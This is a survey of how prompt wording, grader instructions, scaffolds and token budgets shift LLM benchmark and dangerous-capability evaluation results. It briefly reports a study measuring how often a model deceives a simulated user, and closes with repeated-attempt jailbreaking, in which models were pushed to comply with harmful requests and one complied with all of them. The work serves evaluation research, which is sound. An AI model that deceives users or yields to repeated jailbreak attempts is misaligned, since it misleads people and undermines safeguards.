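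With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions depending on the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the grader, the standard deviation was half a point. On a mathematics benchmark, a grading script that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's. Rigid matching therefore seems to cause the instability, and a well-made script can avoid it.

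The wording of the answer options also affects accuracy under log-likelihood scoring. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy on easy science questions by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The paper concludes that the models already had the knowledge. That may be true for some questions, but choosing the paraphrase to which the model assigns the highest probability would favour the correct option even if the model had no relevant knowledge.

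Rigid matching probably affects Brittlebench as well. Its multiple-choice script reads only an answer letter inside a special tag, so it would miss a correct answer in any other form. In one test with a few worked examples before each question, putting quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing would score about 20–25% on these benchmarks, so many outputs presumably contained no answer the script could read.

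The reasoning experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 gives another hint that failed answer extraction may explain part of the wording effect in the main results. The experiment left out questions whose answers the researchers could not extract. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 92.0% on unaltered prompts, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The three word-level changes lowered its score by 2.8 points on average in this experiment, whereas each had lowered it by between 4.3 and 6.5 points in the main results. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from failed extraction, because the two calculations also seem to weight the benchmarks differently.

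Even with better grading, wording still changes whether some questions are answered correctly. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which the researchers take as evidence that wording has little effect on correctness. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and this figure rose to 48% on the hardest part of GPQA.

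Agreement can also come from consistent failure, because a model that knows very little about a subject will fail on nearly every wording. Agreement was highest, at 88%, for GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which that model answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

### Averages and single answers

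Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, using free-form answers to make lucky guesses unlikely. Two automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed a question's meaning, and human annotators who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92–98% of the time. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points. But in the worst case, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings on 23% of questions, and up to 47% of question sets contained conflicting results.

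GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, correctly answered 52.3% of the original questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Taking the most common result across wordings of each question gave a nearly identical score of 52.7%, but the result changed on 16% of the questions.

Some of these changes involve declining to answer, which the factual tests count as a third result alongside right and wrong. On SimpleQA, the result changed for 21.8% of GPT-3.5's questions. The model was right on 9.1% of the original questions, and on 6.8% when scored by the most common result, so at most about 16% of questions can have switched between right and not right. The remaining changes, on at least about 6% of questions, must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

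When the wording changes, gains on some questions largely cancel losses on others, as in table B. Suppose a model scores 85% on 200 questions, and half of the variance in its results comes from wording effects that differ from question to question. Changing the wording then switches about 25 answers between right and wrong, but typically moves the score by only about 2.5 points.

On MMLU, Brittlebench attributed more than half of the variance to its wording changes. Messing, using the total evaluation error method, found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the Brittlebench figure is for single answers, while Messing's is for an average over several wordings, in which many of the wording effects specific to individual questions cancel. If wording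 caused half of the variance of single answers, averaging each question over four wordings would reduce its share to 20%.

That still leaves a gap between 20% and 2.7%, and part of it comes from what each study counts as wording. In Messing's breakdown of single MMLU answers, 20% of the variance was run-to-run noise, and at most about 15% was left for item-by-wording effects. Since Brittlebench can't separate the two, the figure to compare with its "more than half" is about 35%. The wordings also differ. Messing used four versions of an ordinary instruction, whereas Romanou and colleagues included heavy typos and stray quotation marks, some of which probably made answers unreadable. (The two studies tested different models too, so one wouldn't expect an exact match.)

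Messing's small figure is therefore relevant to an average over many questions, but the relevant figure for a single ability is the share within items, which is several times larger.

### Which questions change

Rewording a problem can lead a model to solve one it had failed or fail one it had solved. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the school-level mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording but only 38.2% in every wording. The gap between these last two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all the models and benchmarks.

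The gap between the best and worst cases is so wide partly because adding rewordings can widen it but cannot narrow it. On MMLU, lucky guesses also inflate the best case, so the mathematics problems, which need a free-form answer, are more informative.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. Language models wrote and checked them, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare the checks with human judgment. The most harmful type, which broke a problem into smaller questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the example they print, the original problem gives the thickness of some books. The reworded version asks for the thicknesses one by one, and the part shown contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which would be the right answer if the full version also lacked them. When other models wrote, checked and graded the material,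 the share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one wording fell from about 46% to between 34% and 36%.

Even so, the study suggests how many rewordings an evaluator needs. With the full set of rewordings, answers to 67% of the problems changed between right and wrong at least once. One rewording revealed 30% of these problems, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. An evaluator who sees few changes after trying one rewording therefore still knows little about how others would affect the answers.

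It is also hard to predict which questions a model will answer differently when they are reworded. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) uses 11,469 trivia questions with nine rewordings each. In one example, Llama 3.1 correctly names Wayne Knight as the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, but answers "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" when the question is worded slightly differently. Razavi and colleagues also tested ways to predict whether a model would answer a given wording correctly. On one of the two question sets, the best method was right about 66% of the time, and asking Llama itself was no better than chance.

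Rewording questions can raise a model's accuracy in one subject and lower it in another. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models using AUGMENT, their method for making one type of change at a time, such as replacing words with synonyms or turning active sentences into passive ones. For Gemma 3 12B, average accuracy on eight MMLU subjects fell by 1.4% in relative terms. But accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when the sentences changed voice, and accuracy on econometrics rose by 5.6% with synonyms.

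These subject results are fragile because each subject has only about 100 questions, so a handful of changed answers could produce them. The researchers' filters also handled the switch between active and passive voice worse than any other change. In a sample checked by people, only 43% of the voice changes that passed the filters met the human standard. The results are still a warning for safety evaluations, where a stable average over all of biology could hide a change in the one topic that matters.

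A question can also be faulty in ways that rewording won't reveal. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave each question to six models of increasing strength, 20 times per model and always with the same prompt. They flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. Depending on the set of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA questions but only 4% to 8% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark. Some of the flagged questions they examined, which came from several benchmarks, had faulty content or scoring. The study doesn't measure wording effects, since the wording stayed fixed, but it does suggest that a failure on a hard science question sometimes reflects a problem with the question.

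### Grading instructions and simulated users

Safety evaluations often use a language model to grade long answers, and the grader has its own prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses with 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it graded between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, a difference of 24.2 points. Versions that differed only in surface wording produced a difference of up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1's responses, the difference across all 12 versions was 2.1 points.

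Most of the variation came from requests about copyright, where the share of harmful responses varied by 39.6 points. These requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the 13.4 points by which the average model's score varied. The range was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. Only 5.5% of the chemical and biological responses were harmful on average, so 4.3 points is a large relative change. Zhang had no human labels and could not show which version of the instructions was the most accurate.

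Messing found that the grader's wording had a much smaller effect on the safety benchmark AILuminate, where it explained less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. But another 12% came from graders reacting differently to the same wording, which a study with only one grader, like Zhang's main experiment, would also count as a wording effect. AILuminate also contained few borderline answers, which left less room for disagreement.

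The way evaluators elicit a behaviour can matter as much as how they grade it. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured how often GPT-5.5 avoided deceiving a user played by another language model in 120 conversations. With Grok 4.3 as the user and GPT-5.5 as the grader, GPT-5.5 avoided deception in 82% of the conversations. Repeating the conversations with the same settings gave between 82% and 87%, so differences of less than five points could easily be noise. With GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, the figure rose above 90%.

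Changing only the grader moved the result from 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 95% with Grok 4.3. Requiring stronger evidence of deception also raised the pass rate. GPT-5.5 passed about 80% of the conversations when any plausible sign counted, and over 90% when only unambiguous evidence did.

Averages hid individual disagreements here too. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the graders, their overall results differed by only two points, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations.

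ASSERT measures how a model behaves, and HarmBench measures whether it complies with harmful requests, so neither tests capability directly. Their results are most relevant to capability tests with long written answers, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure, where a grader also has to decide how much detail is enough. They are much less relevant when a script can check the result.

### Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks

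Few studies seem to have directly tested how wording affects models' answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. The obvious benchmarks for such a test are WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. The nearest published experiment may be in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025), which gave models the biology questions from WMDP two at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply in both formats tested. But answering two questions at once is harder than answering one, so this doesn't show how rewording a single question would affect accuracy.

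The shortage may have a practical cause. Most of these studies use a language model to write the paraphrases, and Chataigner and colleagues warn that such a model might refuse to rephrase hateful language. It could easily refuse to rephrase questions about pathogens too.

Evidence on recent models is also limited. The strongest models in these tests of reworded questions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Fogliato and colleagues used newer models, but they varied the simulated user and the grading rather than the wording of a fixed question. Stronger models may well be less sensitive to wording. The small benefit from step-by-step reasoning is weak evidence either way, because it comes from one model tested on damaged text rather than ordinary paraphrases.

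General benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA are reasonable substitutes for WMDP in some respects. They use the same multiple-choice format, so unreadable answers and lucky guesses should cause similar errors. How much rewording can raise a score also depends on how high the score already is. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, solved 94.8% of the school-level mathematics problems in the original wording and 99.0% in at least one wording. On the harder mathematics problems, the figures were 61.8% and 93.6%. If hazardous-knowledge tests behave similarly, rewording can reveal the most missed ability when a model fails a substantial share of the items.

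General benchmarks are a worse substitute for dangerous capability tests when the model has safeguards. A model is more likely to refuse some wordings of a question about a pathogen than of a general science question, so general benchmarks would understate how much results vary, unless evaluators test a version without refusal training. General benchmarks are also a poor guide to open-ended work such as planning an experiment or breaking into a network. Nearly all the evidence on reworded questions comes from short tasks with one checkable answer, and Thakur and colleagues say they don't know whether longer tasks behave the same way.

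## How scaffolds and compute budgets change which tasks are solved

On a task with many steps, the request is only a small part of what the model reads. The scaffold supplies the rest: the list of tools, the output of each command, error messages and whatever remains of earlier steps. Researchers who study longer tasks have therefore mostly kept the wording of the request fixed and varied the scaffold or the token budget.

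A scaffold can affect a result in several ways. It determines which tools the model has, so one scaffold may let the model click through a website while another offers only a search box. A model can also read only so much text at once, and when a long run nears that limit, the scaffold may delete the oldest steps or summarize them, and either can lose a detail the model needs later. In the standard planning loop, ReAct, the model alternates between a little reasoning and an action. Other scaffolds make it write a full plan first or add a reviewer that checks its progress. When a command fails, some scaffolds retry it automatically and others leave the problem to the model. Stopping rules limit how long the model may work and determine whether an answer counts if the model found it but hadn't submitted it.

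Some scaffolds do so much of the task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. In the original scaffold, fixed code did nearly all of this, and the seven models submitted identical, correct data. When the researchers left those steps to the models, four still had perfect scores over five runs, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. Llama could collect records despite its zero. With a scaffold that handled the paging and wrote the final file, it retrieved about 83% of them, but on its own it tended to submit an empty list.

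### One task in three scaffolds

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a result from a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a corrected 39-task version in four scaffolds and described some of the runs in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. One task was to run a program that sorts data into classes and report a standard measure of its accuracy.

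OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed this task in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. The links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so the input folder was empty. The model searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

In Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, GPT-5.4 ran the program, which crashed because the path to the working folder was too long for one of the program's components. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause, turned off the parallel data loading that needed that component, and got the right answer. It hit the same crash and found the same fix in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. An evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent would have recorded a failure on a task that GPT-5.4 could do.

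Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also met broken links in CORE-Agent, but it recreated them and solved the task, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold for this task. The same model failed in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, because the 45-minute limit ran out after it had computed the correct answer but before the system collected it. Under METR's guidelines, the broken links and the late answer would probably both count as spurious failures.

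### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

The overall CORE-Bench scores follow the same pattern. The last column uses Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent was the best of the three scaffolds for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4, so the scores can't be described as a fixed ability for each model plus a fixed bonus for each scaffold. Some model-scaffold pairs also differed in how much reasoning the model did, but GPT-5.4's scores of 51.3% and 94.9% came from the same reasoning setting. Wrong calculations were the most common kind of failure in CORE-Agent, but this may partly reflect the model, since 19 of the scaffold's 26 failures came from GPT-5.4.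 Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, failing seven of the 39 tasks in each, but it failed only one task in both. The results therefore differed on 12 tasks, and the model solved 38 of the 39 in at least one of the two scaffolds. It solved the remaining task in Claude Code.

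This is weaker evidence than it looks because each scaffold had only one run per task. If every task had the same 82% chance of success, two runs in the *same* scaffold would disagree on about 29% of tasks, or 11 to 12 out of 39. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so chance would probably produce fewer disagreements, but estimating how many would require repeated runs in both scaffolds.

The records of what the models did are more convincing. Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a figure in 62% of its CORE-Agent runs and 3% of its Claude Code runs. Across all runs, models succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch. Models in Codex CLI chose repairs much more often than models in CORE-Agent. Models may rewrite more often on harder tasks, which would explain part of the difference in success rates.

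### Controlled comparisons on GAIA and tau-bench

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact on the web or adding up figures in a spreadsheet. The scaffolds were a planner-then-executor design that writes a full plan before acting, a planner-actor-rater design that splits planning, acting and reviewing between three roles, and ReAct. The study used 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question for every pairing of model and scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

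At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude runs that crashed because of an error in Anthropic's web-fetching service, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace prefers the larger figure, which is reasonable because these crashes have nothing to do with ability. But the crashed runs may have involved harder questions, so I would guess the true gap is somewhere in between.

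ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the planning loop and the tools.

The scaffold's effect varied a good deal between models. At Level 2, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Planner-then-executor was Gemini's best scaffold at that level (86%) but Claude Haiku 4.5's worst at Level 1 (23%). Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1 once the crashed runs were removed, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all.

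Recovery from errors may be part of the explanation, though Starace doesn't claim to know the mechanism. In Level 2 runs where at least one tool call failed, models still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The two planning scaffolds also took far fewer actions, about 9 and 6 per run respectively, compared with about 22 in ReAct.

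A smaller test by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this but is weak evidence on its own. They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with 15 tasks per combination and one run of each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers say noise from single runs could be about as large.

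### Agreement between scaffolds

The broadest analysis, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), combines 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The runs cover 54 models (counting a model at two reasoning settings as two), 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, in areas including web browsing, programming and customer service. The paper also uses Harbor Index, a smaller set of difficult tasks with nine models and four scaffolds, to check its conclusions about combining benchmarks.

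They applied generalizability theory, with scaffolds in the place that wordings had in Messing's work. Their main new measure is inter-scaffold reliability, which estimates how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models over the same $n$ tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n + \sigma^2_{MA} + \sigma^2_e/n}$$

Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma^2_{IM}$ comes from models being good at different tasks, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ comes from scaffolds suiting some models better than others, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variance. The numerator contains the variance that two scaffolds share, so a value near 1 means they rank the models nearly the same way.

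The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The CORE-Bench estimate can be high even though a change of scaffold reversed the order of the models in the table above, because the leaderboard includes 34 models on that benchmark. Those models presumably differ greatly in strength, which makes them much easier to rank consistently than three models near the top.

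Adding tasks helps little, because $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is not divided by $n$. With the present scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, were already very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Those rankings are useful to someone buying a system but less useful for a safety claim, because a user with access to the model can put it in another scaffold.

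The most relevant result for dangerous capability tests concerns the task-by-scaffold effect, which the formula omits. A scaffold can make one task easier and another harder for every model, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Hardy and colleagues found that this effect had a standard deviation of 1.03 in log-odds, compared with 0.88 for differences in which tasks suit which model. They estimated an 84% probability that the task-by-scaffold effect is the larger of the two. A model that solves a task half the time in an average scaffold would solve it about 74% of the time in a scaffold that suits the task one standard deviation better, and about 26% of the time in one that suits it one standard deviation worse.

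Effects of this kind can cancel over a whole benchmark, like the item-by-wording effects in table B, so a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Scaffolds may still change the overall score, however. The estimate for the general effect of a scaffold is 0.79, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.74, so the effect could be negligible or very large.

The weakness is that each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one written for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark each. Runs of the same model, scaffold and task were also rarely repeated, so the analysis can't distinguish chance from an effect specific to one combination of the three. Someone evaluating a single model would want to know about that effect. The researchers also report that scores are less reliable than rankings on every benchmark,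 which matters because capability thresholds are based on scores.

### Token budgets

A model can also fail in a good scaffold because it runs out of tokens. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied seven benchmarks and 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six models on the five general benchmarks in a simple ReAct scaffold that summarised earlier steps when the text became too long. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results from a similar set-up, which covered ten models on a suite of 71 short tasks and five on a longer simulated attack. Each task had at least five runs.

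The table shows how much the general benchmark scores rose when the budget went beyond what published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
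| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains in the table are small because it starts from the top of the usual range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts lower and reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Some published tests stop the model after roughly half a million or a million tokens, so they would miss most of that improvement.

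The cyber results are the most relevant to safety. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. On the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

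Newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For one recent model, the horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, AISI estimated a rise from about 2 hours to 14. The gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and much less from using fewer tokens. Newer models had little or no such advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On cyber tasks, however, a token limit that was high enough to test last year's model may lead evaluators to substantially underestimate this year's.

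AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest cyber tasks on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It also solved the sixth on every attempt, but only after the institute removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and says that it understates what they can do.

AISI also tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a long series of steps. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview also completed the other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model finished The Last Ones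 with fewer than 30 million tokens, so none would have completed it under a 10-million limit. AISI expects scores to keep rising if the limit is raised above 100 million.

### What to report

A larger budget usually raises scores or leaves them unchanged. If the model doesn't know its budget, a run that stops at 10 million tokens is the first part of the run that continues to 50 million. Continuing can add a success but can't remove one, as long as a task counts as solved once the model has found the answer. McFadyen and colleagues score their runs this way, so their curves can't fall. This scoring rule suits hacking tasks, where a model that has broken in has succeeded whatever it does next. It suits advice less well, because a model can find a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. This sometimes happened on HealthBench, and scoring only the final answer lowered the results.

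Changing the scaffold can cause a model to solve some tasks it previously failed and fail others it previously solved. When Opus 4.5 was switched from CORE-Agent to OpenCode, it gained six CORE-Bench tasks and lost six others. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, but there is no reason to expect a model using either scaffold to solve every task it solves with the other.

For budgets, the natural thing to report is a curve of success against tokens. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those two results could fall on opposite sides of a capability threshold. A curve would show both, and whether the score was still rising when the test ended. McFadyen and colleagues measure this from the last doubling of the budget:

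$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the success rate in percentage points and $g$ is the expected gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if the current rate continues. A model whose success rate rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million has a $g$ of about 10, so its score is clearly a lower bound. The researchers call remaining growth weak when $g$ is below 1. Readers can't make this check for many published results. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 stated no token limit.

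Extending a curve by eye is risky, though. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that the gains eventually shrank. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested five models on 134 long tasks and found that progress on individual tasks was very uneven even though the average was smooth. An evaluator therefore can't use a steady rise in the average to predict when a particular dangerous task will become solvable.

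Scaffolds have no natural order, so their results can't be plotted on an equivalent curve. An evaluator has to run several scaffolds and publish the results for each task, with repeated runs so that readers can tell a scaffold effect from luck. Starace points out that testing even one alternative scaffold would show whether a headline score is fragile. But Opus 4.5 got the same CORE-Bench score with two scaffolds while solving a different set of tasks with each, a difference that only task-by-task results would show.

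The effect of a larger budget also depends on the scaffold, so each curve applies to only one scaffold. With OpenCode, 9 of the 20 failed CORE-Bench runs reached the time limit, mostly after repeated attempts to fix the same problem, and some might have succeeded with more time. With CORE-Agent, 14 of the 26 failures came from calculating incorrectly or choosing the wrong number to report. A larger budget doesn't help a model that has already submitted the wrong number unless the scaffold lets it check the answer and try again.

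## What changes when each question gets its best prompt

An evaluator who tries several wordings or scaffolds on every item ends up with a grid of success rates, and there is more than one way to turn that grid into a score. Let $p_{ij}$ again be the chance that the model solves item $i$ with prompt $j$, where prompts may now differ in wording, scaffold or both. With $n$ items and $m$ prompts, success under a typical prompt ($T$), under the best single prompt ($S$) and under each item's own best prompt ($Q$) are:

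$$T = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij} \qquad S = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_{ij} \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j p_{ij}$$

The scores always satisfy $T \le S \le Q$. $T$ is the average of the $m$ prompts' scores on the whole test, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so $T \le S$. The prompt with the highest score on the whole test does no better on any item than that item's own best prompt, so averaging over the items gives $S \le Q$. $S$ and $Q$ are equal only if a single prompt is at least as good as every other on every item.

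In table A, the model gives the same result for every wording of an item, so all three quantities are 50%. In table B, $T$ and $S$ are also 50%, but $Q$ is 100% because every item has a wording that works.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the gap between $S$ and $Q$ when choosing between 21 models rather than between prompts. Using the best single model for each of 16 benchmarks gave an average score of 82.4%, and using the best model for each question would give an average of 88.8%. The gap is calculated the same way for prompts, but its size may differ.

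### Committing to one prompt or trying them all

$Q$ describes a user who somehow knows the best prompt for an item and runs it once. A user who runs every prompt and keeps any correct output does better, with a success rate on item $i$ of:

$$U_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})$$

If a model solves an item 10% of the time with each of ten prompts, its success rate with the best prompt is also 10%, but running all ten prompts once each produces at least one success 65% of the time.

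Studies that run each prompt once and count the items solved at least once measure $U$, but their figures are easy to misread as $Q$. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, measured both for three open models, running each 30 times on 500 mathematics problems. The best single model solved 96.1%. Choosing the best model for each problem gave 97.4% ($Q$), and running all three and keeping any correct answer gave 98.0% ($U$). With only one run per model, the apparent per-problem best would have ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which run was recorded. Running one of the strong models three times was practically as good as running all three models once.

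These gaps are small partly because two of the three models solve nearly every problem. In Chen's earlier work with 11 small models on the same problems, counting any correct answer added 3.5 points to the per-problem best, compared with 0.6 here. In the wording studies, Phi-4 solved 99.2% of school-level problems in at least one of about 20 wordings. That figure is a value of $U$, so it is an upper estimate of $Q$.

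### Repeated attempts

A user can also run the same prompt many times. If each run succeeds with chance $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ runs fail with chance $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, usually written pass@k, is therefore:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. With a rate of 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance, and a hundred give a 63% chance.

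For a user who can recognise success, rewording a failed prompt is at least as good as repeating it. Suppose the user first picks a wording of item $i$ at random. Repeating that wording fails twice with an average chance of $\operatorname{E}_j[(1-p_{ij})^2]$, whereas picking again at random fails twice with chance $(1-p_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the item's average success rate. The difference is:

$$\operatorname{E}_j[(1-p_{ij})^2] - (1-p_i)^2 = \operatorname{Var}_j(p_{ij})$$

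This is the variance in success between wordings of that item. Within-item variance is therefore the average gain from choosing the wording again for a second attempt, rather than repeating the first wording. In table B, repeating the first wording leaves success at 50% and choosing again raises it to 75%, a gain of 0.25. In table A the variance is zero, so rewording is no better than retrying.

As attempts increase, the failure rate on each item falls exponentially, but the average failure rate across a whole test often falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in data on small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. In both data sets, the negative logarithm of the average success rate usually fell as a power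 of the number of attempts. This quantity is close to the average failure rate when the success rate is high.

The reason is that the items don't share one success rate. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved the items with rates well above $1/k$, and has probably not solved those with rates well below it. The failures that remain therefore come mostly from the items with very low rates. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is:

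$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

About 9% of items remain unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every item had a success rate of 50%, the average on the first attempt would be the same, but only 0.1% of items would remain unsolved after ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of items near a success rate of zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. When $b$ is smaller, more items have tiny success rates and the average failure rate falls more slowly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, the exception in the data, fits this explanation. Attackers got it to comply with every harmful request within their budget of attempts, so it had no tail of requests with success rates near zero, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

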